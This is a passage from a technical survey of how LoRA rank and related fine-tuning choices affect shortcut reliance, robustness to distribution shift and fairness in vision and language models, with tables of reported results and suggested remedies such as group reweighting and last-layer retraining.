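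The second pattern was less consistent across models and tasks. Under heavy insertion, the gap was smaller at rank 64 than at rank 1 in 11 of the 18 combinations with results. On IMDB, the gap fell from 20.1 to 7.0 points in the smallest model, but only from 0.95 to 0.85 in Llama-3-8B. On the biographies, the gap grew with rank in all three models tested. Sekhsaria and colleagues say the exceptions typically occur when a model does poorly on the task itself.

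There is a further problem with the gap, which is that it has a ceiling. Let q be the share of one class that contains the cue, C the number of classes, and e the model's error rate on unaltered texts of that class. The cue can correct at most a share q × e of the class, and averaging over the classes divides this by C:

gap ≤ q × e / C

For IMDB with q = 0.5, the gap can't exceed 25 points. The smallest model's gap of 20.1 points at rank 1 means it misclassified at least 81% of that class when the cue was missing. A model that learns to judge reviews better has a lower e, so its gap can shrink even if it still follows the cue whenever the cue appears. The evidence for single tokens is stronger on this point because the smallest model's accuracy on unaltered reviews stayed mostly flat as rank increased, so the growing gap suggests growing reliance.

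Much of rank 1's disadvantage under heavy insertion also came from short training. The paper's main text describes training until convergence, but its appendix lists 500 steps for the models with fewer than a billion parameters. In the smallest model, the gap at rank 1 exceeded the gap at rank 64 by 13.2 points after 500 steps, 2.7 after 5,000 and 0.9 after 30,000.

*LoRA Users Beware* (Sekhsaria et al.) describes no fully fine-tuned baseline, so it compares LoRA ranks but not fine-tuning methods. Its revised abstract claims that LoRA itself makes models vulnerable to shortcuts, and that LoRA setups with fewer trained parameters are more vulnerable to heavy insertion of spurious tokens. The experiments support the second claim, at least after short training. Testing the first would require a comparison with full fine-tuning, because a fully fine-tuned model might rely just as much on a cue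 that perfectly predicts the label.

A single inserted token in a long review is roughly like a small mark in the corner of a photograph, while inserting many tokens is more like a lake that fills half of it. If the text results carried over to images, a higher rank would increase reliance on the mark and, after short training, reduce reliance on the lake. This is a guess, because images differ from text and Waterbirds includes training images that conflict with the cue.

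### Rank and inherited bias

A planted cue is a new shortcut, but Das, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *Low-rank finetuning for LLMs*, studied whether fine-tuning removes a bias that a language model already has. They collected toxic or stereotyped completions that Llama-2 7B and OPT 1.3B generated for prompts about gender and sexual orientation. They then used another language model to generate five harmless alternatives to each completion, and fine-tuned the original models on those alternatives.

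Full fine-tuning removed most of the harmful completions that reflected the models' inherited bias, while LoRA at low ranks kept most of them. The team also measured how far each model's next-word probabilities had moved from those of the original model. This distance grew with LoRA rank, but it was much larger for full fine-tuning than for LoRA at any rank tested. Because the study includes a fully fine-tuned baseline, its results are evidence about the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning as well as the choice of rank.

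However, the low-rank models may have learned too slowly. Das and colleagues list one learning rate for this task, and by default they trained each model for one epoch and ran each experiment once. LoRA often needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning, so raising the learning rate or training for longer might have removed more of the bias at the same rank.

They also trained classifiers to tell positive from negative texts and measured the difference in accuracy between the two classes. For GPT-2 on short sentences, in the more balanced of two settings, the difference was 17.4 points at rank 2, 19.5 at rank 8, 14.2 at rank 64 and 8.8 with full fine-tuning. For OPT 1.3B on the same task, it was between 6.9 and 7.7 points for every method. The groups compared are the classes themselves, so the result concerns class imbalance rather than a shortcut. OPT's figures on film reviews are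 identical in both settings, which may be a copying error.

*On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models* (2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on language and vision models and found that LoRA was not consistently worse on the worst-off group. With ViT-Base, LoRA was less accurate than full fine-tuning on the worst-off group in one test, estimating age from photographs of Black people's faces. The difference disappeared with Swin-v2-Large, a larger vision transformer. On some tasks, LoRA needed a higher rank to match full fine-tuning's overall accuracy.

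*FairLoRA* (2024) varied the rank in several vision models and found that neither fairness nor performance steadily rose or fell with it. Low ranks gave similar results to high ones in most experiments, which the paper contrasts with the results of Das and colleagues. But *FairLoRA* adds a fairness term to the training loss, which may offset some effects of rank. A demographic group can also have low accuracy because it has few training images or its images are harder to classify, so neither vision study directly measures reliance on a shortcut.

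### Do vision models need a higher rank?

In *LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers*, Zimmerman, Bobe and colleagues (September 2026) compared LoRA ranks of 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. They adapted DINOv3 ViT-L, which has about 300 million parameters, to distinguish man-made objects from rocks and other clutter in sonar images of the seabed. Only 431 of the 67,083 test images contained a target, so they measured the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is more informative than accuracy when targets are rare. A perfect classifier has an AUPRC of 1.

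| Method | AUPRC, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.300 ± 0.011 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 0.686 ± 0.033 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 0.679 ± 0.027 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.698 ± 0.046 |

Performance was flat from rank 4 to rank 64 and lower at rank 2 (0.623). Rank 64 has 12.58 million trained adapter parameters, 16 times as many as the 786,000 at rank 4, but the increase made no measurable difference.

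LoRA and full fine-tuning were also statistically indistinguishable, but they may still differ. When Zimmerman and colleagues paired the runs by random seed, full fine-tuning was ahead of rank 64 by 0.018 ± 0.060, so the data are compatible with a substantial advantage for full fine-tuning or a smaller one for LoRA. The uncertainty was even larger with ViT-S, at ± 0.151.

The test images came from different places than the training images, which makes this a harder test than a random split. But the study didn't divide the images by a shortcut such as seabed type, and an average that stays flat can hide large changes in a small group, such as the blond men in CelebA.

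Tastan, Laskaridis and colleagues (2025), in *LoFT*, state as known that image tasks need higher ranks than language tasks, and for that reason they test no image model below rank 4. LoFT is a version of LoRA whose optimizer steps imitate those of full fine-tuning. On four image datasets, three of them medical, LoFT with ViT-Base averaged 76.1% at rank 16, 75.0% at rank 8 and 74.3% at rank 4. The 1.9-point drop from rank 16 to rank 4 is larger than the drop of about 1 point in each of their three language models.

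This is weak evidence, because the tasks differ in much more than the type of data. Ordinary LoRA at rank 16 averaged 75.5%, close to 75.9% for full fine-tuning. LoRA was 1.8 points ahead on images of diabetic eye disease and 2.1 points behind on DomainNet, which covers several visual styles. The rank an image task needs probably depends on how much its images differ from the pretraining images and on the number of classes. The sonar results show that even a large change in the type of image doesn't always require a high rank.

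### Label noise and a second descent

In many models, test error falls as capacity grows, then rises to a peak around the point where the model can just fit every training example, and then falls again. This pattern is called double descent, and wrong labels make the peak higher. Ma (2026), in *LoRA's Second Descent Extends Beyond Parameter Parity*, tested whether raising LoRA's rank also produces double descent.

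The main experiment used DeiT-Tiny, a small vision transformer of width 192, and 5,000 images from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Ma gave 20% of the training images wrong labels and applied LoRA to the query, key and value matrices of the last six layers. For the reference model, Ma trained the same matrices directly, with no limit on rank. Ma measured error by negative log-likelihood, which is high when the model gives the correct class a low probability.

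| Trained part | Trained weights relative to the reference | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 0.007 | 1.571 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 0.44 | 2.102 |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 0.89 | 2.089 |
| LoRA, rank 192 | 1.33 | 2.069 |
| LoRA, rank 576 | 4.00 | 1.983 |
| LoRA, rank 768 | 5.33 | 1.953 |
| Same matrices, trained directly | 1.00 | 1.979 |

Rank 1 had by far the lowest error. The error climbed steeply between ranks 16 and 24, where the adapter could first fit 99% of the training labels, including the wrong ones. It peaked at rank 64 and then fell, but LoRA did not match the reference model until rank 576, with four times as many trained weights. Raising the rank to get past the peak therefore makes little practical sense.

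Rank 1 also beat the reference model on two of the three other vision transformers, but did slightly worse on the third, DeiT-Small. With correct labels, error rose only mildly with rank. With noisy labels, choosing the learning rate, weight decay and stopping point on clean validation images reduced the rise in error from 0.53 to 0.16. Much of the harm from a high rank therefore came from training long enough to memorize wrong labels.

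Ma cites related results on label noise. In a theoretical analysis, Steele (2026) found that the best rank decreases as noise increases, and Zindari and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy falls as rank increases when noise is strong. But Kim and colleagues (2024) found that the limited capacity of PEFT methods also makes correctly labelled examples harder to learn.

That last result matters most for shortcuts because, when a model relies on the background, the label of a waterbird on land contradicts its prediction, just as a wrong label would. An adapter too small to memorize wrong labels might also fail to learn from the 56 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds training set. A larger adapter can fit them, but might do so by memorizing the individual photographs instead of learning what waterbirds look like. Low rank could therefore improve average accuracy on noisy data but reduce worst-group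 accuracy.

### Settings that change along with the rank

Studies that report an effect of rank often change something else at the same time.

**Parameter count.** The number of trained parameters depends on the rank and on which matrices the adapter covers. In a ViT-B/16, all of these adapters have exactly 589,824 parameters:

| Adapted matrices | Layers | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Query and key | all 12 | 16 |
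| Query, key, value and output | all 12 | 8 |
| Query and key | last 6 | 32 |
| Query | last 6 | 64 |

Comparing only the first two rows wouldn't show whether a difference in reliance on the background came from the rank or from the choice of matrices. Parameter count alone is a poor predictor of robustness, because two adapters with the same count may behave quite differently.

**Effective rank.** Awofeso and colleagues varied the nominal rank r from 1 to the full width of the language model RoBERTa, tuning the learning rate for each rank. The stable rank of the update, which measures how evenly its strength is spread over directions, stayed within a narrow range. Adapters with nominal ranks of 16 and 64 may therefore differ less than one would expect from those ranks. But stable rank doesn't fully explain differences in error. When Ma used a penalty to raise it from 11.2 to 40.3, the error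 fell by only about a tenth of the amount needed to match the low error at rank 1.

**Scaling constant.** Some people hold s fixed, so the multiplier s/r shrinks as the rank r grows. Others hold s/r fixed. Zimmerman and colleagues set it to 2, and Ma set it to 1 in the main experiments. With Adam and Gaussian starting values in A, the average first update is the same size at every rank if s is fixed, but grows in proportion to r if s/r is fixed, which makes it 32 times as large at rank 64 as at rank 2. With s/r fixed, a rank sweep at a single learning rate therefore also changes the speed of training. Ma also tried other scaling rules and learning rates, and the steep rise in error remained whenever the adapter could fit the noisy labels.

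### A rank sweep for Waterbirds

A useful sweep changes only the rank, retunes the learning rate each time, and includes models that separate the effect of rank from the effect of choosing certain matrices. This version uses a ViT-B/16:

1. Apply LoRA to the query and key matrices of all 12 layers at ranks 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256, with s/r fixed.
2. Train three reference models from the same checkpoint: a linear probe, a model in which only the head and the query and key matrices train, without a rank limit, and a fully fine-tuned model.
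3. Try five learning rates for each of the eight models with one random seed, and choose between them by the same validation rule.
4. Train each model at its chosen rate with five new seeds. Ma recommends new seeds because a score from the seed used for tuning favours methods whose results vary more.
5. After every epoch, record the accuracy on each group in both the training and test sets. At the end, compute the stable rank of each update.
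6. Plot worst-group accuracy against rank, with average accuracy on the same chart.

This takes 80 runs. At 50 epochs each, they process about 19 million images in total, equivalent to roughly 15 passes through ImageNet-1k. Ranks 1, 16 and 256 would be enough for a first look. Ranks above 384 save no parameters, because an adapter on a 768 × 768 matrix then has more parameters than the matrix itself.

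Comparing ranks requires several seeds for each rank, because the best score among single runs is partly luck. *Latent Space Factorization in LoRA* reported a spread of ±8.1 points on Animals. If that spread is a standard deviation and five ranks are equally good, the best of five single runs will on average score about 9 points above the ranks' true accuracy. Sampling error in a small test group adds to this.

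### Reading the curve

The training accuracy on the rare groups helps to explain the shape of the curve.

| Worst-group test accuracy as rank rises | Training accuracy on the rare groups | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises too | Small adapters haven't fitted the rare groups |
| Rises | Near 100% at every rank | Larger adapters learn features that work better on new birds |
| Falls | Near 100% at every rank | Larger adapters memorize the rare images |
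| Falls | Falls too | Larger adapters rely more on the shortcut, or their training is unstable |

**A rising curve** is a reason to raise the rank, but if the small adapters haven't fitted the rare groups, training them for longer may work just as well. In the planted-cue experiments, longer training removed most of the disadvantage of rank 1. If the curve levels off below the fully fine-tuned model, the model with unrestricted query and key matrices can help explain why. If that model does as well as full fine-tuning, the rank limit is probably the cause. If it does no better than LoRA, adapting the value or MLP matrices is more promising than raising the rank.

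A falling curve favours a lower rank only if accuracy on the other groups does not fall too. If every group loses accuracy at about the same rate, the larger adapters are overfitting in general and may not rely more on the background. Swapping the backgrounds in the test images would show whether they do. An earlier epoch of the high-rank model should also be compared with the final low-rank one, because stopping earlier may be easier than changing the rank.

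**A U-shaped curve**, with the lowest worst-group accuracy at middle ranks, would resemble Ma's results with noisy labels. Training for longer tests whether memorization is the cause. When Ma doubled the training from 40 to 80 epochs, the peak in error moved from rank 64 to rank 32, because smaller adapters then had time to fit the wrong labels. If the low point on Waterbirds also moves to a lower rank, memorization is a likely cause, and a small adapter or earlier stopping is sensible. If it doesn't move, a badly chosen learning rate at the middle ranks is the first thing to rule out.

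## Whether robustness to other shifts carries over to shortcuts

LoRA is considered robust mostly because of tests on unusual images, such as sketches of objects that the model learned from photographs. These tests don't isolate the effect of a shortcut. If LoRA handles such images better than full fine-tuning because it keeps more of the pretrained features, it may also resist shortcuts better, but that depends on what those features contain.

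### LoRA on shifted versions of ImageNet

The best of these tests comes from Mai and colleagues, who adapted CLIP ViT-B/16 to ImageNet with 100 training images for each of its 1,000 classes. The head started from CLIP's text vectors for the class names, so the model could classify images before any tuning. They then measured accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images and on four shifted sets:

- ImageNet-V2: new photographs collected by the original procedure
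- ImageNet-R: paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 classes
- ImageNet-Sketch: sketches of all 1,000 classes
- ImageNet-A: natural photographs from 200 classes that a ResNet-50 misclassified

| Trained part | ImageNet | Average of the four shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 75.0% | 42.5% |
| LoRA | 76.6% | 55.9% |
| Houlsby adapter (two small networks inserted in each layer) | 75.0% | 56.9% |
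| Bias terms only | 75.3% | 55.4% |
| Layer normalization only | 74.8% | 55.9% |

LoRA was 13.4 points ahead of full fine-tuning on the shifted sets. All eight PEFT methods in the comparison, including two that train only a few existing weights, scored between 54.7% and 56.9%. The advantage therefore doesn't require a low-rank update.

General accuracy can't explain the advantage either, because the Houlsby adapter and full fine-tuning were equally accurate on ImageNet. This check matters because models with higher ordinary accuracy usually do better on shifted images too. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, allow for this with a measure called effective robustness:

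ρ(f) = Acc_shift(f) − β(Acc_ref(f))

Acc_ref is the accuracy of model f on ordinary test images, and Acc_shift is its accuracy on shifted ones. The function β, fitted to models trained only on the original dataset, predicts Acc_shift from Acc_ref. Small gains are hard to interpret without this adjustment. *LoR-VP* (2025) claims superior robustness on the same four sets for a low-rank method that modifies the input image. The method's average on those sets is only 0.7 points above a linear probe's, and its ImageNet accuracy is also 0.5 points higher.

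LoRA probably preserved CLIP's robustness rather than adding to it. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) reports that zero-shot CLIP, apparently the same ViT-B/16, has 68.3% accuracy on ImageNet and averages 58.4% on shifted sets. That average may cover a slightly different collection of sets, but it suggests that accuracy under shift fell by a few points with LoRA and by about 16 with full fine-tuning.

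The learning rate may account for part of the difference. Mai and colleagues list a single rate for this experiment, 0.00003, but searched between 0.001 and 0.01 in their VTAB-1K experiments. LoRA may therefore have changed the model less than it normally would. Wortsman and colleagues found that a higher learning rate can improve accuracy on the original dataset while greatly reducing it on shifted ones. They also found that they couldn't tell from accuracy on the original dataset which settings were best for the shifted ones.

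### Scaling the update back

Wortsman and colleagues recover much of the lost accuracy by averaging the weights of the original and tuned models, a method called WiSE-FT, or WiSE for short. With θ₀ for the original weights and θ₁ for the tuned ones, the new weights are:

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

The mixing weight α lies between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to LoRA's scaling constant. Mixing produces one network of the usual size, so running it takes no extra compute. The fine-tuned model started from the original's weights, and accuracy stays high at every α between the two, whereas averaging the weights of two unrelated networks normally produces a useless one. On six shifts outside the ImageNet family, such as satellite images from new places, α = 0.5 raised accuracy by 1.7 to 23.2 points over the fine-tuned model and lowered accuracy on the original distribution by at most 0.3 points.

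For a LoRA layer, interpolation amounts to scaling the adapter:

(1 − α)W₀ + α(W₀ + (s/r)BA) = W₀ + α(s/r)BA

Mai and colleagues apply this interpolation to LoRA and also interpolate the head between its text-based starting weights and its tuned ones. Interpolation improved the PEFT methods on both ordinary and shifted images, but it helped full fine-tuning enough to overtake them on both. They plot the results without listing the values, so the size of the lead is uncertain.

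This reversal suggests that the rank limit is unlikely to explain LoRA's original advantage. Multiplying an update by α shrinks all its singular values by the same factor and leaves its singular vectors, rank and stable rank unchanged. A full-rank update can therefore be at least as robust as LoRA's once it is small enough. The size of the update is a more plausible cause, although interpolating the head probably contributes too.

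Interpolation could also test this explanation on a shortcut. One could scale the LoRA and full fine-tuning updates to several sizes without retraining, then compare the models' worst-group accuracy at equal average accuracy. If the difference between the methods disappeared, the size of the update would explain it better than rank does.

### Gains that come from more shortcuts

Higher accuracy on shifted images doesn't necessarily mean less reliance on shortcuts. In *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) found that a model interpolated between the original CLIP model and the fine-tuned one correctly classified a substantial number of the images that both had misclassified.

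They explain this with an example of two models that classify dogs, cows and camels. Both use the animal's shape, but one also relies on the background and the other on the fur. In training, cows stand on grass and camels have brown fur. The test image shows a brown dog on grass:

| Model | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
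| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The average of the two models is right even though each model is wrong, because their shortcuts favour different wrong classes. The combined model uses more shortcuts than either model alone, but each shortcut has less influence. Lin and colleagues support this account with a mathematical model and with experiments on coloured digits that have several spurious features.

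With only two classes, averaging two models' outputs can't correct a mistake they share. If both models score "landbird" higher than "waterbird", so does any weighted average. Averaging weights isn't exactly the same as averaging outputs in a deep network, so there may be exceptions. Still, a method that improves accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes by correcting shared mistakes could do little for Waterbirds, where one background shortcut misleads both models in the same way.

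Interpolation also requires an original model that can already do the task. Most pretrained vision transformers lack a text-based head, so *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) starts from a linear probe for these models. On Waterbirds, Ghosal and Li's linear probes had lower worst-group accuracy than their fully fine-tuned models, so moving the weights towards a probe could make the shortcut problem worse.

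### Adversarial examples and unseen domains

LoRA's advantage on shifted images also depends on the experiment. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) trained 231 models with seven methods, including LoRA, full fine-tuning and linear probing. All started from a Base-size ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k. They tested two kinds of robustness repeatedly during training.

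Adversarial robustness was measured as accuracy on images in which each pixel had been changed by at most 1/255 of its range, with the changes chosen to increase the model's error the most. On Caltech256, a set of everyday objects in 256 classes, four of the methods tested, including LoRA and full fine-tuning, reached about 90% ordinary accuracy within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the altered images rose to about 25% near step 400, then fell to about 10% by the end. The decline was slightly more gradual for LoRA than for full fine-tuning. Over all of training, LoRA had a better trade-off between ordinary accuracy and adversarial robustness on four of five datasets, including the CUB bird dataset, but a worse one on Caltech256.

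To test the second kind of robustness, they used DomainNet, which shows the same classes in six styles, such as clip art and real photographs. They trained each model on one style and tested it on the others. Accuracy on the unseen styles closely followed ordinary accuracy, then levelled off and later declined only slightly. Full fine-tuning had the highest peak accuracy on unseen styles, 73 ± 2%, and the linear probe had the lowest, 61 ± 5%. The other methods were fairly similar.

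In this comparison, LoRA had no advantage over full fine-tuning, and freezing the features completely gave the worst result. Several differences could explain the contrast with Mai and colleagues' results. CLIP's image-caption training may provide features for paintings and sketches that ImageNet-21k pretraining doesn't. Li and colleagues also chose a separate learning rate for each method, and on DomainNet LoRA's rate was 2.5 to 5 times that of full fine-tuning.

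The results also show that a model can become less robust in one sense while remaining stable in another. Adversarial robustness is a particularly poor guide to shortcuts, because a lake in the background is still recognizable after each pixel changes by 1/255. A classifier that relied only on the background might therefore resist such changes well. In the mathematical model that Li and colleagues use to explain their results, one strongly predictive feature is robust and many weakly predictive ones are fragile. Water in Waterbirds, which agrees with the label 95% of the time, would count as a robust feature in that model. Robustness to pixel changes also usually requires special training, and Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *FullLoRA* that standard LoRA struggles to match full fine-tuning at it.

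### A direct test with a spurious tint

*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) tests whether pretraining protects against shortcuts as well as against unfamiliar images. It distinguishes out-of-support shifts, which introduce something absent from the training data, such as night-time photographs after training on daytime ones, from in-support shifts, which change only how often familiar combinations occur. The shift in Waterbirds is roughly in-support, because the training set includes all four combinations of bird and background, though two are rare.

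They start with logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. If the training inputs lie in a subspace W_ref and the loss has a minimum, gradient descent reaches the weights:

ŵ = w*_ref + the part of w_init orthogonal to W_ref

The training data alone determine w*_ref, and w_init is the vector of starting weights from pretraining. The classifier keeps its pretrained response to directions that are absent from the training data, as in Salman and colleagues' account of the yellow square. But if water and birds both vary in the training images, the starting weights don't affect how much the fully trained classifier relies on each.

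To see whether this holds for deep networks, the team altered ImageNet in several ways. In one version, a colour tint predicted the class in training but not in the test images. In another, the tint appeared only in the test images. They fully fine-tuned two pretrained ViT-B/32 models, CLIP and AugReg, and measured their effective robustness relative to a ViT-B/32 trained from scratch. This robustness was substantial for the unseen tint but close to zero for the spurious one. Neither changing the strength of the spurious correlation nor training a linear probe before full fine-tuning made a real difference.

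The same pretrained models were thus robust to unfamiliar images but did no better than expected against a shortcut. This is the most direct evidence against inferring one kind of robustness from the other. Zero effective robustness means that the models did about as well on conflicting images as their ordinary accuracy would predict, not that they failed on every one. The experiment used full fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether models fine-tuned with LoRA would have relied less on the tint.

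Pretraining also gave little benefit on ImageNet-V2, which looks very similar to ordinary ImageNet. The highest effective robustness among 55 pretrained models was 1.80 points, though some of the same models had far more on ImageNet-Sketch. An average over four shifted sets, like the one Mai and colleagues report, therefore combines shifts where pretraining helps by very different amounts.

The rule probably weakens when training data are scarce, which may be why more pretraining helped on Waterbirds in Ghosal and Li's experiments. Waterbirds has 56 training photographs of waterbirds on land, too few to show how varied such birds may look in new ones. Better pretrained features could help the model recognize new birds, which would improve accuracy on every group without specifically reducing the model's reliance on the background.

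### From preserved features to fewer shortcuts

The argument that LoRA resists shortcuts because it keeps pretrained features needs four premises:

1. LoRA changes the pretrained features less than full fine-tuning does.
2. Those features represent the core feature well.
3. They don't represent the shortcut in a form that the head can easily use.
4. The adapter doesn't learn the shortcut from the biased training images.

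Mai and colleagues' results fit the claim that LoRA changes features less, but only at one low learning rate. LoRA's first step can also change a layer's response to inputs where full fine-tuning would not. Consider a single linear layer and an input direction x that is orthogonal to all the training inputs. Under full fine-tuning with plain gradient descent, Gx = 0, where G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's weights, so the layer's response to x doesn't change. Under LoRA, the response changes in proportion to GAᵀAx, which is usually not zero because the random matrix A mixes directions.

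This effect averages to zero over random seeds but can matter in a single run. If the training inputs vary along only one direction and A is Gaussian, the typical change along x is 1/√r times the average change along the training direction, or 25% at rank 16 and 100% at rank 1. LoRA can therefore disturb features that are irrelevant to the new task, although much of the effect should cancel across layers. Full fine-tuning can also change such features in a deep network, because later layers receive altered inputs.

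Keeping the features fixed wouldn't settle the matter either, because the head can still use them differently. Wortsman and colleagues show this with the CLIP model ViT-L/14, comparing the zero-shot classifier with one whose final layer had been tuned on ImageNet:

| Test set | Zero-shot | Tuned final layer |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 85.4% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 70.1% | 75.9% |
| ImageNet-R | 88.9% | 84.2% |
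| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.2% | 57.4% |
| ObjectNet (household objects in varied scenes) | 70.0% | 66.2% |
| ImageNet-A | 77.2% | 75.3% |

Accuracy fell on four of the five shifted sets even though the image features were identical. The new head had learned to weight those features to suit ordinary ImageNet images. On Waterbirds, the head could similarly learn to give water more weight.

The adapter can learn a shortcut too. Low rank didn't prevent this in the language models that Sekhsaria and colleagues trained on planted tokens.

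Whether the full argument works depends on the shortcut and the task:

| Situation | Example | Likely effect of keeping the pretrained features |
|---|---|---|
| New shortcut, well-represented core feature | Handwritten digits next to photographs | Less reliance than full fine-tuning |
| Features already represent the shortcut clearly | Water behind birds | Little protection, because the head can use it |
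| Pretrained model already relies on the shortcut | Inherited gender bias | The reliance tends to persist |
| Features represent the core feature poorly | Objects unlike those in pretraining | Possibly more reliance, if the shortcut is the best available cue |

Linear probes relied on the shortcut less than fully fine-tuned models did in Trivedi and colleagues' digit experiments, but more in Ghosal and Li's Waterbirds experiments. These results fit the contrast between digits and water. LoRA could behave differently from a probe in both cases because it also changes the features.

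The spurious tint suggests that a shortcut being new to the model isn't enough to favour LoRA. Artificial tints that match the class are presumably rare in pretraining, but pretrained features may encode overall colour clearly, in which case the head could use the tint as easily as a familiar background. A small mark that the features barely register would be a better case for LoRA.

Before adapting the model, one can check how easily a head could use a shortcut. On Waterbirds, one would train two linear probes on the frozen features of the validation images, one to predict the bird type and the other to predict the background. The validation set is suitable because its backgrounds are balanced within each bird class. The probes' balanced accuracy on the test set would then show whether bird type or background is easier to read from the features. If the background probe did at least as well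 as the bird probe, preserving the features would be a poor reason to expect that a LoRA-tuned model won't rely on the background.

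## Reducing shortcut reliance in an adapted model

The remedy to try first depends mostly on which labels are available. The best-supported remedies use images with group labels. Three newer methods are meant to suppress the shortcut without group labels, but the evidence for them is weaker, and only one has reported results on vision transformers.

| Available labels | Remedy | Models in the experiments below |
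|---|---|---|
| Groups, for all training images | Reweight the groups during training | ResNet-50 |
| Groups, for a small held-out set | Retrain the last layer on balanced data | ResNet-50 and some vision transformers |
| Shortcut only, on separate images | Penalize overlap with a shortcut adapter | ViT-Base with LoRA |
| None | Factorised adapter | ViT-B/16 with LoRA |
| None | Spectral truncation | Fully fine-tuned language models |
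| None | Gradient-based identification | Language models with LoRA |

### Reweighting groups during training

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all images, so the 56 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds training set have little influence. Group reweighting averages the loss within each group first, and then across the groups:

L = (1/4) × sum over groups g of (average loss on group g)

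Each waterbird on land then counts about 62 times as much as each landbird on land (3,498/56). Every group has a quarter of the total weight, so the background no longer predicts the label. Drawing training images equally often from each group has the same effect on average. Neither method changes the adapter, so both work as easily with LoRA as with full fine-tuning. Group DRO goes further and minimizes only the worst group's loss.

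Yazdan Parast and colleagues list results for ResNet-50. They ran the ordinary training themselves and took the other two rows from an earlier paper with the same setup:

| Method | Waterbirds: worst group | Waterbirds: average | CelebA: worst group | CelebA: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.6% | 90.2% | 30.6% | 95.8% |
| Group DRO | 91.4 ± 1.1% | 93.5% | 88.9 ± 2.3% | 92.9% |
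| Last-layer retraining | 92.3 ± 0.2% | 93.3% | 88.3 ± 1.1% | 91.3% |

These gains are much larger than any difference the evidence so far establishes between LoRA and full fine-tuning. But they come from convolutional networks with all weights trained, so a LoRA-adapted ViT could gain more or less.

On CelebA, if the average accuracy counts each test image once, last-layer retraining classifies at least 104 more of the 180 blond men correctly but makes about 900 more errors overall. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often blond men appear in the images the model is used on and how much each kind of error matters.

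Reweighting can fail when the model memorizes the rare images, because the weights have little effect once the loss is near zero in every group. When this happens, training accuracy on a rare group such as waterbirds on land is near 100%, but test accuracy on that group stays low. Stopping training earlier, as Sagawa and colleagues did with group DRO, may then help more than increasing the group's weight.

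### Retraining only the last layer

The second remedy keeps the adapted features and replaces the head. It is known as deep feature reweighting (DFR), and it needs group labels only for a held-out set. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, use this version:

1. Freeze the network and compute the features of each held-out image.
2. Fit a new linear head that minimizes the group-balanced loss above, plus γ times the squared size of the head's weights.
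3. Choose γ by five-fold cross-validation, then refit the head on the whole held-out set.

Retraining the classification head on balanced data takes very little compute. It can work because the features often encode both the bird and the water, and the old head learned to use the water to predict the label. On balanced data, using the water no longer reduces the loss.

Worst-group accuracy before the head is retrained can be a poor guide to what the features contain. Wang and colleagues trained a network in two ways and got worst-group accuracies of 69.0% and 78.9%, but after they retrained the heads, the accuracies were 90.6% and 90.3%. They therefore retrain the head for several saved checkpoints before choosing one. Their final procedure reached 93.1% on Waterbirds and 89.3% on CelebA with ResNet-50. However, they fit and rank the heads on the same validation images, which could favour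 heads that overfit. Ranking by cross-validated accuracy would be safer when the validation set is small.

No new head can recover a core feature that the network doesn't encode. The balanced head is itself a probe for this, as long as it is tested on labelled images that it wasn't trained on. Fitting a second head on the original pretrained features helps to locate the problem:

| Worst group, adapted features | Worst group, pretrained features | Likely explanation | Next step |
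|---|---|---|---|
| High | High or low | The old head was the main problem | Keep the new head |
| Low | High | Adaptation weakened the core feature | Try an earlier checkpoint or scale the adapter back |
| Low | Low | The core feature is missing, or there are too few labelled images | Label more images, or reweight groups and train the adapter again |

The two explanations in the last row are hard to separate, because a low score from one way of fitting the head doesn't prove that the features lack the information needed. On Stanford Cars, which has 196 types of car, Yazdan Parast and colleagues found that DFR reached 82.7% accuracy on features fine-tuned for the task but only 32.8% on unchanged ImageNet features. Their own method, HSFM, reached 85.1% with a linear head on the same unchanged features.

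HSFM also trains only the head. It adjusts the feature vectors of a small set of training images until a head trained on them does better on the highest-loss validation images. It uses group labels only to choose settings. With a frozen CLIP ViT-H, a very large vision transformer, it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 68.4% to 80.5% and average accuracy from 89.4% to 94.1%. Yazdan Parast and colleagues also report consistent worst-group gains on Waterbirds and CelebA with a ViT-B/16 first trained in the ordinary way. Neither transformer was adapted with LoRA, but the results suggest replacing the head can help a ViT too.

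The size of the held-out set matters. MetaShift, a set of images of cats and dogs in different surroundings, has 81 validation images. DFR's worst-group accuracy on MetaShift was 72.8%, compared with 64.1% for ordinary training and 77.2% for HSFM. Even 81 images were useful, though Yazdan Parast and colleagues think the small set limited DFR's performance.

### Shortcut labels on other images

Sometimes the task labels and shortcut labels belong to different teams and cover different images. Kamalaruban, Burrell and colleagues studied this situation in *Fairness-Aware Low-Rank Adaptation Under Demographic Privacy Constraints* (2025), using ViT-Base and LoRA at rank 4. They trained one adapter to predict gender and froze it, then trained a second adapter for the task with a penalty meant to keep the two orthogonal.

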